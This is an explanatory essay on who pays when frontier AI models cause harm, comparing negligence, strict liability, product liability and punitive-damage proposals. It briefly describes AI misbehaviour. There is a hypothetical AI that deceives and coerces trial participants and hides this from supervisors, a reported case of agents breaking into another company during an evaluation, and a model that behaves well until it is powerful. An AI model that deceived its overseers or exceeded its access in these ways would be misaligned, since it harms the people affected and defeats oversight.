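# Who Pays for Systemic Harm from AI? Developer Liability and the Record of the FDA, OSHA and the Clean Air Act

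## What liability is and what makes a harm systemic

Liability is a legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying money. In the United States, the rules come mostly from tort law, which is largely the work of state judges and lets an injured person sue for compensation. These rules already cover *developers*, the companies that train and release the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A *deployer* is a business that builds a developer's model into its own product or runs it for its own purposes. Congress has written no general rule on who pays when one of these models causes harm, and lawyers, legislators and the companies disagree about how much of the cost should fall on developers.

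The question of who pays for harm is older than AI. When a product or an industry does harm, the cost falls on the company's shareholders, insurers, customers or workers, on taxpayers, or on the victims themselves.

### One injury and its payers

In an invented case, a home-care company runs a medication assistant on a developer's model. The assistant tells a 50-year-old machinist to take ten times his usual dose of insulin. He takes it and survives with brain damage. His hospital bills come to $400,000 and he will lose $600,000 in wages, so the injury costs $1 million.

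Suppose first that he never sues. The company's shareholders lose nothing. His health insurer pays most of the hospital bills and spreads the cost over everyone who buys its policies. If he is on Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, taxpayers pay instead. He and his family bear the loss of his wages, less any public disability benefits he receives.

Now suppose he sues the company and wins the whole $1 million. The company has a liability policy with a $100,000 deductible, so its shareholders lose $100,000 and its insurer pays $900,000. At renewal the insurer raises the premium. The company covers the increase by charging its customers more or skipping a pay rise for its carers, and if it can do neither, its shareholders bear the increase too. The machinist's lawyer keeps a third, a common fee, which leaves him about $667,000 for a $1 million injury.

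If the company instead has no insurance and only $150,000 in the bank, he wins the same judgment, but the company goes bankrupt and he collects at most $150,000. The other $850,000 of the loss stays with the people who would have borne it if he had never sued.

So a judgment settles only who is legally liable, and the one who pays and the one who ends up poorer can be two other parties. With the policy in place, the home-care company was liable, its insurer paid, and its customers may have borne much of the cost through higher prices.

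### What a plaintiff has to prove

Negligence is the default basis for holding someone liable. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists four things the plaintiff (the person suing) must prove: that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the plaintiff suffered an injury of a kind the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between them is direct enough that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the result. The machinist might argue that a careful company would have had a nurse check every dose the assistant proposed, and that a nurse would have caught this one. According to the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026),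 ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

Under strict liability, defendants pay for the injuries they cause even if they took reasonable precautions. It applies to activities that courts class as abnormally dangerous. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the standard examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. The plaintiff still has to prove the injury and its cause, and has to persuade the court that the activity is abnormally dangerous, which is the hard step for AI. Courts consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, and how useful and common the activity is, and they seldom add new activities to the class (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*). They also tend not to hold a maker strictly liable for a dangerous object once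 it has left the maker's hands, which could shield developers of models that users can download.

Product liability covers businesses that sell defective goods. The plaintiff must show that the defendant sells such products commercially, that it sold this one in a defective condition, and that the defect caused an injury. The defect may lie in the manufacture, the design or the warnings. The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) dates the spread of strict liability for products, which made recovery much easier, to the 1960s; from the 1980s many states passed laws that cut it back. Ramakrishnan observes that the strict liability tests for design and warning defects often come close to negligence. It is also unsettled whether software is a product or a service, and only negligence would apply to a service.

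Public nuisance law protects rights shared by the whole public, such as clean air or a passable road. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant unreasonably interfered with such a right. A state or city usually brings the claim, because a private person can sue only after suffering a different kind of harm from the rest of the public. The typical remedy is an order to end the nuisance or money to clean it up, so individual victims may receive nothing even if the claim succeeds. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* counted a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI in August 2026, with allegations ranging from wrongful death to "dangerous public nuisance".

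A regulator's fine differs from all of these because an agency can impose it for breaking a rule even if nobody got hurt, and the money goes to the government. If a regulator fined the home-care company $1 million, the machinist would receive none of it unless a statute directed it to him. Damages require an injury and aim to restore what the victim lost. A court may add punitive damages only for egregious conduct. Courts treat the breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, so a violation that leads to a fine may also lead to damages.

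### Shared causes and purely financial loss

Several parties usually contribute to harm from an AI model. Axios lists the company that made the model, the cloud provider that hosts it, the company that customised and deployed it, and the user who gave it the task. Some victims will not know that a model played a part in their loss. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a person who may never learn that a thief used AI to steal their bank login.

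Even a victim who can identify the developer must show that the developer's careless act caused the injury. If the developer skipped a round of safety testing, the plaintiff has to show that the testing would have found the fault and changed the release. Weil has argued that the opacity of AI models will make this very hard. Ramakrishnan responds that courts relax the proof required when the ordinary rule would shut out a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. The best-known precedent he cites is a 1980 California decision on DES, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women and that harmed their daughters decades later. The daughters could not identify who had made the pills their mothers took, so the court let them recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to their market share. Courts also relaxed the proof of causation in asbestos cases.

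The DES and asbestos precedents help AI plaintiffs less than they seem to, because in those cases the disease could be traced to the substance and the doubt was about which company had supplied it. After a cyberattack or a suicide, the parties may dispute whether the model made any difference. Developers also have some control over the evidence. As Ramakrishnan explains, a model that runs on the developer's own servers can leave logs, while one that anybody can download is much harder to link to a particular crime, so the riskier form of release can leave the developer less exposed to liability.

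The other limit is the economic loss rule, which bars most negligence claims for financial loss when the plaintiff suffered no injury or property damage. Justice Cuéllar (2019) applied the rule for the California Supreme Court in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases*. About 100,000 tons of natural gas had escaped from a storage site near Los Angeles over four months, and some 15,000 residents moved out. Local businesses, including a martial arts school and a day care, lost their customers and sued the gas company. They claimed no injury or property damage and could not recover their losses.

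The court's main reason was that it could find no sound way to limit who could recover. The businesses proposed a line five miles from the leak. Cuéllar saw no reason to pay a shop 4.9 miles away but not one 5.1 miles away, or to exclude employees who lost wages when the shops lost business. He also drew on an argument from earlier federal cases that an insurer cannot price unlimited liability, while a shop knows its own turnover and can insure against losing it. Courts in Washington, D.C. and Connecticut had already refused lost wages to workers after a flood and an explosion closed their workplaces. The main exception is a "special relationship", where the defendant mishandled a transaction meant to benefit the plaintiff, as when a notary's error invalidates a will.

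The rule also limits negligence claims over AI. Suppose a careless developer releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer. A human seller who did the same would commit a tort and perhaps a crime, but Ramakrishnan argues that under existing doctrine the customer has no negligence claim against the developer, because the loss is purely financial. He wants courts to extend the duty of care to such cases. Courts in California, at least, have some room to do so, because the gas leak opinion leaves open whether the same line-drawing problems arise "in cyberspace".

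### Three kinds of systemic harm

The EU AI Act treats systemic risk as a property of models. It presumes that a model has the capabilities that make its risk systemic once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*). Who pays for a harm depends less on the size of the model than on how the harm is distributed, which can happen in three ways.

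A systemic harm can be a single catastrophe, such as a saboteur using a model to shut down a power grid, or a worm that a model wrote during a test escaping and spreading to millions of machines. The second scenario is no longer far-fetched. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation, and more than a dozen state attorneys general have since asked OpenAI to preserve its documents, Axios reported.

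When chatbots harm users, the result is many separate injuries to people with different histories. Each case looks like an ordinary lawsuit, and the harm is systemic only because there are many cases.

Some harms are diffuse, as when workers lose jobs to automation or when false and machine-made text degrades what the public can learn about an election. Nobody harmed in these ways can point to the one act that injured them.

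| Route | Single catastrophe | Many separate injuries | Diffuse effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Covers death, injury and property damage; excludes most lost business | Covers physical injury, suit by suit; covers emotional harm only in narrow cases | Almost nothing |
| Strict liability | Possible, if a court calls the activity abnormally dangerous | Unlikely for a chatbot in everyday use | Nothing |
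| Product liability | Only if the model is a product and reached the market | The natural fit, if a chatbot is a product | Nothing |
| Public nuisance | Open to states and cities | Arguable, if the injuries amount to a public health problem | The closest fit on paper |
| Regulator's fine | Any breach of a rule; no payment to victims | The same | The same, if a rule exists |

Product liability applies to goods placed on the market, so it does not cover a worm that escapes from a laboratory, a stolen model, or many of the models that developers give away, as Ramakrishnan points out. Negligence covers all of these cases, which may be where a catastrophe is most likely to start.

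A catastrophe also brings up the problem of the *judgment-proof* company, one that cannot pay the damages it could owe. The trouble begins before any accident, because a company that can lose only what it has will disregard the part of the loss beyond that. Ramakrishnan supplies figures. A developer has assets of $5 billion, and its model could cause $200 billion of damage. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1% chance of the disaster; an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves 0.5%. The extra $40 million would cut the public's expected loss by $1 billion, which is 0.5% of $200 billion. It would cut the developer's own expected loss by $25 million, which is 0.5% of $5 billion. If the developer owes damages however careful it was, and consults only its balance sheet, it will not spend the $40 million. (Ramakrishnan uses the example to defend negligence, under which the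 extra care might spare the developer the judgment.)

Courts mostly do not hold anyone liable for diffuse effects. Tort law generally does not compensate purely financial losses such as lost wages, and replacing a worker with a better tool is not a tort. Damage to an election or to public information does not injure anyone in particular, so van der Merwe and colleagues look to regulation for such harms. Without regulation, the displaced worker bears the cost, and taxpayers share it through public benefits.

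Three American systems have dealt with harms like these for decades. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs may be sold and what their labels must disclose. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets workplace safety standards, inspects workplaces and fines employers. The Clean Air Act, which the Environmental Protection Agency administers with the states, limits what factories, power stations and vehicles may emit. All three combine federal safety rules with some arrangement, generous or not, for people the rules fail to protect, and the arrangements differ enough to compare. Drugs and workplaces injure many people separately, while air pollution does a small amount of damage to each of many people, none of whom can trace it to its source. None of the three closely matches a single catastrophe. Kierans and colleagues regard civil nuclear power as the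 most direct parallel for that, and a 1957 statute caps what the nuclear industry can owe.

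## The case for making developers pay without proof of fault

Some lawyers and campaigners want developers to pay for the harm their models do even if nobody can prove carelessness. Their economic argument is that a developer profits from releasing a model while much of the danger falls on people who never bought it, so a developer that does not have to pay for harm will take too many risks. Removing the need to prove fault solves only part of this problem, because a large enough disaster would cost more than the developer could pay. The main proposals therefore also look for ways to charge for losses that exceed one company's assets.

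### Waiting as a precaution

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who compares frontier AI to blasting and pet tigers, argues that negligence courts examine only a narrow range of a defendant's choices. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether his trip was worth the danger to other people. Weil expects courts to treat AI in the same way. If OpenAI does all the standard testing before it releases a model, and a criminal then gets round the safeguards to run a huge internet scam, OpenAI will probably not be liable, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. The victim has to name a precaution that OpenAI should have taken, and Weil points out in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that not releasing the model does not count as one.

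Weil considers delaying a model's release the most important precaution. Nobody yet knows how to make a very capable model reliably safe, so it may be sensible to hold one back until safety techniques improve. A developer that had to pay for all the harm its model did would have a reason to wait, and could judge whether waiting was worth the cost. Weil trusts that judgment more than a regulator's because the companies know more about their models than any agency does.

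He proposes using the legal category of abnormally dangerous activities, which he thinks covers training and releasing models with unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable goals. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, reaches the same conclusion from developers' admission that they do not know what their technology can do.

A judge would decide whether training a frontier model is abnormally dangerous. Weil told the podcast host Daniel Filan, in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that courts are currently unlikely to apply that label to any software development. He still considers it a modest step, since the court would only be adding to an existing class. The test of how common an activity is may be an obstacle. Few companies train frontier models, but many people use them every day, and a court that looked at use instead of training could find the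 activity common.

### Charging for a disaster in advance

Strict liability does not solve the judgment-proof problem, so Weil would add punitive damages when a model causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it cannot find enough volunteers honestly, it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, which makes $10 million in ordinary compensation. The jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, which is divided among the participants as punitive damages of $20 million each.

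A hypothetical developer is worth $500 billion, and each year its models carry a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The expected cost to the public is $1 billion a year. The developer can lose only the $500 billion it has, so its own expected loss is $50 million a year, and it can ignore the other $950 million unless the awards make it take that amount into account.

Suppose that the same fault in its models also has a 1-in-100 chance each year of causing a lesser accident. If the courts add $95 billion in punitive damages to the compensation for each such accident, the developer expects to pay an extra $950 million a year, which closes the gap. It would then spend up to about $1 billion a year to remove the fault, rather than about $50 million.

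Weil sets out how to divide such a sum among the victims in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. Each plaintiff's punitive award, S, is

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm that the developer could never pay for, here $950 million a year. CP is the plaintiff's loss, and CT is the total loss the developer should expect from lesser accidents. If each lesser accident injures 200 people and costs each of them $1 million, CT is 1% of $200 million, or $2 million a year. Each plaintiff's $1 million loss is half of CT, so each receives half of N, or $475 million. The 200 plaintiffs together receive $95 billion.

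The last term adjusts for how closely the plaintiff's injury is linked to the risk of disaster. EP measures how much precautions against that injury would also reduce the risk of disaster, and EA is the average of that measure across all the lesser harms. A plaintiff gets less when those precautions would do little to prevent a disaster.

The clinical trial example leaves out the probability of the accident. An award of $2 billion charges the developer for the whole risk only if an accident of this kind was certain to happen. If the chance was 1 in 10, the developer expected to pay only $200 million, and the award would have to be $20 billion to cover the whole risk. The formula accounts for the probability because CT is an expected loss.

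The $95 billion award works only if several demanding assumptions hold. The court must get the 1-in-10,000 figure roughly right. The lesser accidents must come from the same fault as the disaster, so that fixing one fixes the other. Victims must discover what happened, sue and win every time; if only half of them do, the award has to double. The developer must still have $95 billion when the judgment arrives, and its managers must have believed, when they released the model, that a court would make the developer pay.

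Even if all of that holds, the punitive damages would not go to the people harmed in the disaster. Weil accepts this because he sees punitive damages as a deterrent, and he has suggested that some of the award could go to someone other than the plaintiffs. If the $10 trillion disaster struck after one such judgment, the developer would have $405 billion left. Victims would collect about four cents for each dollar they lost, instead of the five they would have collected without the earlier award. The victims, their insurers and taxpayers would bear the rest.

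### Juries, warning accidents and the Constitution

Critics doubt that a jury can estimate the risk of a disaster that never happened. In the invented case, the plaintiffs' expert might estimate the yearly chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 and the developer's expert at 1 in a million. The award would be $95 billion under the first estimate and $950 million under the second. Weil replies that juries often choose between experts, and that their errors do little damage if they fall evenly on both sides. He adds that a regulator has to estimate the same risk, at least implicitly, before anything has gone wrong. The jury can study an actual failure, and it could also hear evidence from tests of the model. Evaluators would estimate whether the model could take each route to a disaster and how likely it was to do so, and the total would be a minimum estimate of the risk.

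His point about regulators is only partly convincing. A regulator with a rough estimate can still order a cheap precaution, whereas the size of a punitive award depends entirely on the estimate. A jury's errors also don't cancel out when the sums are this large. If the jury awards a tenth of the right amount, the developer pays only that tenth, but if it awards ten times the right amount, or $950 billion, the developer can pay only $500 billion, so on average it pays less than it should.

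The economist Robin Hanson has instead proposed a fixed formula in which damages rise with each item that applies on a checklist of danger signs. Weil finds the checklist arbitrary, but he would be happy for legislators to enact a good formula.

Another objection is that the lesser accidents may never happen, and Weil concedes that his scheme depends on them. His rule of thumb is that 1,000 lesser accidents for every catastrophe would let punitive damages cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, while 10 would probably be too few for the most extreme risks. The invented case assumes 100 lesser accidents for each disaster. With only 10, the award would have to be $950 billion, almost twice what the developer owns. Taking everything it has would still leave about $450 million a year of the risk uncharged.

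Weil's main reply is that the accidents do not have to happen, as long as developers expect that they might. But developers may then work on preventing embarrassing small failures without fixing the cause of a large one. The formula discourages this by making each award larger as the accidents become rarer, but that stops working once the award exceeds what the developer can pay. It also does not address a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to do serious damage, which may be the most dangerous kind. For developers that underrate the risk or expect few warnings, Weil would require insurance, so that a more cautious party has to agree before release. If warning accidents turn out to be unlikely, he would consider requiring government approval, as the FDA does for drugs.

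The law is the hardest obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. They are also reluctant to award a high multiple of the plaintiff's compensation, because constitutional due process limits the size of punitive awards. The multiple is 200 in Weil's clinical trial and 475 in the invented case. Weil knows of no precedent for basing an award on a harm that did not occur, and he doubts that courts could relax these rules for AI alone.

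Weil therefore looks to legislatures. A statute could drop the malice requirement for AI and tell developers in advance what they might owe, and he thinks this notice could meet much of the constitutional concern. It would not obviously meet the complaint that the award is out of proportion to the injury. Weil also acknowledges that legislators almost never change the law to make suing easier, and that many of the state legislators he talks to are afraid of crossing the technology industry. He hopes that after a serious scare, making companies pay will look mild compared with a ban. He has not dropped the idea. Harvard College (2026) listed a February talk in which he was to present strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages together.

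### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a draft law that any state could adopt. It would impose strict liability by statute, so it would not depend on judges accepting Weil's argument, but it includes no punitive damages or insurance requirement. In a summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute argues that victims cannot prove carelessness or a defect when the evidence is inside the developer's labs, and that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that cannot test or repair the model.

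The bill applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations in a training run, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and that control a general-purpose model capable of catastrophic harm. It declares developing, training and releasing such models abnormally dangerous, and a developer cannot defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own. A parent company that manages the developer's AI work from day to day is also liable, but lenders and passive investors are not, even if they have put billions into the developer.

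If several frontier developers contributed to a model, such as when one built it and another retrained it, they are jointly and severally liable, so a victim can collect the full amount from any of them. That developer can then recover a share from the others. Unaffiliated deployers, resellers, cloud providers and users are exempt, as are universities, though people can still sue them under other laws.

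To count as a catastrophe under the bill, the harm must include at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths, injuries and property damage can add up over twelve months, so the bill could cover many separate chatbot injuries as well as a single disaster. The machinist with the insulin overdose would have no claim under it unless the same developer's models had caused substantial injuries to at least 499 other people within a year. He would then have to prove their injuries as well as his own, and the bill does not relax the ordinary requirement to prove that the model caused the harm.

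**Open-weight releases.** Under the bill, developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can run and modify it would be strictly liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe within five years of release, including one caused by somebody else's modified version. Courts are usually reluctant to hold a maker strictly liable once a dangerous object has left its hands, and the bill would reverse that. A developer could owe damages for a model it gave away, while a small company that altered the model and sold it would be exempt.

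**Contracts.** A developer might require the home-care company to cover any damages the developer has to pay. The bill would void that promise for claims brought under it, along with any term in a user agreement that forces victims into arbitration or limits what they can recover. The developer could still charge the home-care company more, so customers could end up paying part of the cost.

Under the bill, anyone who suffers catastrophic harm could sue, alone or in a class action, within six years of discovering the injury. A state attorney general could also seek court orders and civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit where the harm involves critical infrastructure. The bill does not direct the penalties to victims or address purely financial loss. If a model shut down a power grid, courts would have to decide whether a shop that lost a week's trade could recover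 its losses. Businesses near the California gas leak lost on that question.

The bill would help most after a disaster if the developer can afford the damages. Victims would not have to prove fault, but in the $10 trillion case they would still be competing for $500 billion.

### Making rivals share the loss

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that when a frontier developer cannot pay for all the harm it is responsible for, the other frontier developers pay the rest. Friedman, who was a law student when he published the paper, borrows the idea from state insurance guaranty associations, through which the surviving insurers cover claims against a failed one. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is, which regulators might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

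If five frontier developers, each worth $500 billion, paid everything they had, victims of the $10 trillion disaster would collect $2.5 trillion. The industry's expected loss would rise from $50 million to $250 million a year, still a quarter of the true cost. Weil similarly estimated that joint liability in general raises the largest payable loss by less than a factor of ten.

Friedman expects much of the benefit to come before any disaster. Developers that might have to pay for a rival's recklessness would have a reason to monitor that rival, agree on common safety practices and share safety tools that they now have little reason to develop for others. He points to large American law firms as a precedent, since they compete for clients but insure one another through jointly owned insurers. He would add an exemption from antitrust law so that developers could cooperate without fear of prosecution.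 But his suggested measures of risk are poorly suited to this aim, because computing power, model size and revenue mostly reflect how big a developer is. A developer that spent heavily on safety would owe as much as a careless rival of the same size.

Sharing the loss could also make each developer more careless, because its rivals would pay part of the damages. Friedman's simplest remedy is to collect from rivals only after the responsible developer has spent everything it has. He hesitates to require this because bankruptcy might destroy a company on the verge of a safety breakthrough or put its technology into worse hands. He suggests that an agency could make exceptions, or that the rivals' payments could be loans the company must repay. Such exceptions would weaken the deterrent for the largest developers, which could most plausibly claim to be too important to fail.

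Friedman also acknowledges that his scheme depends on the underlying liability rules. The other developers owe nothing until a court finds one developer liable, so if victims seldom win, developers have little reason to watch their rivals.

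## The case for negligence law backed by safety regulation

Under negligence law, a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing, even if its model injured someone. If the machinist sued the developer over his insulin overdose and the jury found the testing adequate, the loss would stay with his health insurer and his family. Ramakrishnan defends this rule against the many scholars who want developers to pay without proof of fault. He also thinks lawsuits alone cannot govern frontier AI, and wants government or neutral outside experts to supervise developers before harm occurs.

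### The cost of charging for every injury

His main objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for all the harm their models do but receive only part of the benefit. In an invented case, a medical chatbot is worth $100 million a year more to its users than they pay for it. Its unavoidable mistakes cost some of them $20 million a year, and it earns the developer $10 million a year. Under strict liability the developer would lose $10 million a year and withdraw the chatbot, leaving its users $80 million a year worse off. Under negligence the chatbot stays on the market, and the injured users and their insurers bear the $20 million.

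Strict liability could also change how a model answers. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding how freely its model should discuss safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer to harm themselves, it will train the model to refuse far more often than is good for everyone else.

Gabriel Weil responds that governments should subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan doubts this would work, because a general grant leaves the developer with the same reason to block a risky answer. The subsidy would have to reward particular capabilities in particular circumstances, and he thinks no legislature is likely to create such a subsidy.

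Strict liability could instead apply only to abnormally dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan asks where a court would draw the line between a model that can attack a power grid by itself, one that finds flaws in sophisticated code and one that finds flaws in simple code. These capabilities differ mainly in how much risk they carry, so a judge would have to weigh risks against benefits, as in a negligence case. This is a good argument against letting judges draw the line. It is weaker against the Future of Life Institute's model bill, which relies partly on computing power and the size of the harm.

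### How a jury would judge reasonable care

Under California's standard instruction, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. In a case against a developer, they could consider how it tested the model, whom it gave access to, and whether its staff followed up on signs of misuse. They would not need to understand the model's inner workings. Ramakrishnan points out that juries already judge carmakers by their policies and accident rates, and judge human error without a theory of the brain.

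He also disputes Weil's claim that negligence law ignores the decision to release a model. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Courts don't ask whether the view justified the extra danger when a truck driver takes a longer, prettier route, but Ramakrishnan attributes this to social norms about driving, which don't extend to releasing a dangerous AI system. He found no case in which a developer argued in its defence that its model's misbehaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers have argued instead that they took reasonable precautions.

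The drug precedent covers an extreme case, though, and frontier models are useful to millions of people. The developer in the earlier hypothetical imposes an expected disaster cost of $1 billion a year. If its models do several billion dollars of good, a jury could find it reasonable to release them, and the victims of a disaster would then recover nothing, so Weil's worry still applies in cases like this.

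Ramakrishnan would make negligence easier to prove when a model has plainly malfunctioned. If a chatbot urges a suicidal teenager to kill himself, the family could take the case to a jury without other evidence that the developer was careless. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful. The rule would not help the family of a lawyer who asked a chatbot about suicide for his research and later used the information to kill himself, because the chatbot did not clearly malfunction.

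The wider duty of care he proposes for financial loss would also cover emotional injury. It would apply when a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, such as engaging in sexual conversation with a child. State judges would have to adopt both changes.

Plaintiffs must also prove causation, but strong evidence of carelessness can make that easier. In a 1998 case, Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. In a 1962 case, a crewman fell overboard, and more than five hours passed between the last time he was seen and when anyone noticed he was missing. The captain made no attempt to rescue him, and the court ordered full damages although nobody could show that a search would have saved him.

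### Treating the model as a product

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, would rely more on product liability. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she argues that courts should look for defects in the AI itself, since outsiders can see little of how developers work. To decide whether something is a product, she would ask whether it is a mass-market good that exposes the public to widespread harm. ChatGPT qualifies because everyone starts with the same system, while a model that a law firm has trained on its own files looks more like a service.

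Most claims would allege either a design defect or a failure to warn. In a design defect claim, the plaintiff argues that the product is unreasonably dangerous even when the maker builds it as planned. Most courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits, and some require the plaintiff to identify a safer alternative. The machinist might argue that the developer could have added a check to block any dose far above the patient's usual one.

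In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff argues that the maker should have disclosed a danger that users would not notice. If the developer knew that its model sometimes misplaced decimal points and never told the home-care company, the machinist could bring this claim even if no better design existed. If the developer had given a clear warning, it could argue that the home-care company should pay for ignoring it.

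Sharkey adds that a maker's duties continue after the sale. A developer that tested its model before release would still have to watch for new dangers, and might have to act even on those that a customer's changes had helped create. She relies on a case in which the Supreme Court held that a turbine's maker could be responsible for failing to warn about parts containing asbestos that another company had added.

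Ramakrishnan objects that developers largely discover a model's behaviour through training rather than design it. Jurors looking for a safer design may overlook a developer's failure to do enough testing or hire enough people to monitor misuse. He also thinks product liability focuses too much on customers. He cites a case in which a third party turned fertiliser into a bomb and a court rejected a claim against the manufacturer, partly because the fertiliser was as safe as a farmer would expect. The interests of customers and third parties may conflict in the same way when a safeguard against biological weapons makes a model less useful to legitimate researchers.

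The two scholars disagree less than this suggests. Design and warning claims already resemble negligence claims, and Ramakrishnan is open to strict product liability for egregious malfunctions. In many states, a plaintiff can bring negligence and product liability claims together.

### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Both kinds of claim can discourage a developer from investigating its own model. Suppose a developer suspects that its chatbot encourages self-harm in very long conversations. If it runs a study that confirms the suspicion, a plaintiff's lawyers can demand the results and use them to show that the chatbot can cause the injury and that the company knew. If the company released the chatbot anyway, that knowledge makes a finding of negligence more likely and may justify punitive damages. Without the study, the lawyers have to find the evidence themselves.

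This could make ignorance cheaper for a company. In an invented example, ten families would each sue for $5 million. If the company has no study on file, each family has a 20% chance of winning, so the company expects to pay $10 million. If it runs a study, it finds a fix that prevents half the injuries, but the other five families each have a 60% chance of winning. The company then expects to pay $15 million, although it has halved the harm. The study reduces its expected damages only if the fix prevents at least seven of the ten injuries.

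Failing to test can itself be negligent, which should encourage companies to test. But the plaintiff must then prove that a test would have uncovered the fault, which is usually harder than showing the jury a damning report. Calabresi's reasoning would make this easier, because a jury could infer causation when a company skipped a test meant to prevent the kind of accident that occurred.

Strict liability would not remove the problem, and Ramakrishnan thinks it could make the problem worse. A study showing that a model can cause harm hurts the company even more when the plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness, and proof that the company knew of the risk could still increase the damages. He worries about this more in AI than in other industries because federal agencies can order carmakers and chemical companies to test their products, but no comparable system covers frontier models.

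In *Behind the Curtain*, an Axios column from October, VandeHei and Allen (2026) similarly predict that company lawyers will push for less candour, because frank warnings help plaintiffs prove that a danger was foreseeable. They also give the opposing view, that developers will cite their warnings and precautions in their defence. Neither source shows how much AI developers have held back, since the column is a forecast and Ramakrishnan draws mostly on lawsuits over toxic substances. Some developers still publish unwelcome findings. Ramakrishnan notes that in June 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

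Sharkey believes lawsuits bring out information. Drug trials cannot reveal every danger, so new risks appear once many more people take a drug. The threat of lawsuits gives makers a reason to keep monitoring the drug and to report what they learn. Lawyers also investigate, and Ramakrishnan cites evidence that their work has led to car recalls. But drug companies have to run clinical trials before they can sell a drug, so the FDA and plaintiffs start with a substantial record. An AI developer, by contrast, can choose not to create much of that record.

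### Choosing between lawsuits and regulation

The classic comparison of liability and regulation is Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argued that the choice between them depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

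Shavell thought companies usually know more than regulators about their own risks and precautions, which favours liability. AI companies do know more about most everyday decisions involving a chatbot, and Ramakrishnan notes that the leading experts are concentrated in those companies. Shavell also recognised that a regulator may do better when information is expensive to produce and a company has little reason to look for it. Finding out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen is such a case, because the answer could hurt the company in court and help rivals that paid nothing for it.

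Developers' limited ability to pay for the harm they cause favours regulation. In Ramakrishnan's earlier example, a developer with $5 billion has a model that could do $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose a basic safety programme for $10 million, an advanced one for $50 million or a comprehensive one for $200 million. The comprehensive programme cuts the chance of disaster to 0.1%, from 1% under the basic programme. He argues that negligence law gives the developer a reason to choose the advanced or comprehensive programme over the basic one.

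The figures support him only in part. With the basic programme, the developer expects to lose $50 million in damages, or 1% of its assets. It would upgrade to the advanced programme if the jury would accept that as reasonable care, because spending another $40 million would remove the expected loss. But if the jury would accept only the comprehensive programme, the developer would keep the basic one, because it would have to spend another $190 million to avoid a $50 million loss. The public would then miss out on a $1.8 billion reduction in its expected loss. A regulator could require the comprehensive programme whatever the developer's assets.

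The chance of a lawsuit depends on the harm, since the machinist knows what injured him but the victim of a stolen bank login may not know how it was stolen. Shavell thought regulation had the advantage over liability when harm is spread over many people, appears years later or is hard to trace to its source. All three can apply to AI, especially to models that anyone can download.

Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation, because courts and lawyers have little to do until somebody is hurt, while a regulator must pay its inspectors every year. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, and an agency that spent $100 million a year inspecting them would pay for itself if it cut the annual chance of a $200 billion disaster by 0.05 percentage points. Inspecting the thousands of businesses that deploy those models would cost much more, so lawsuits may be the cheaper way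 to police them.

### The regulator this depends on

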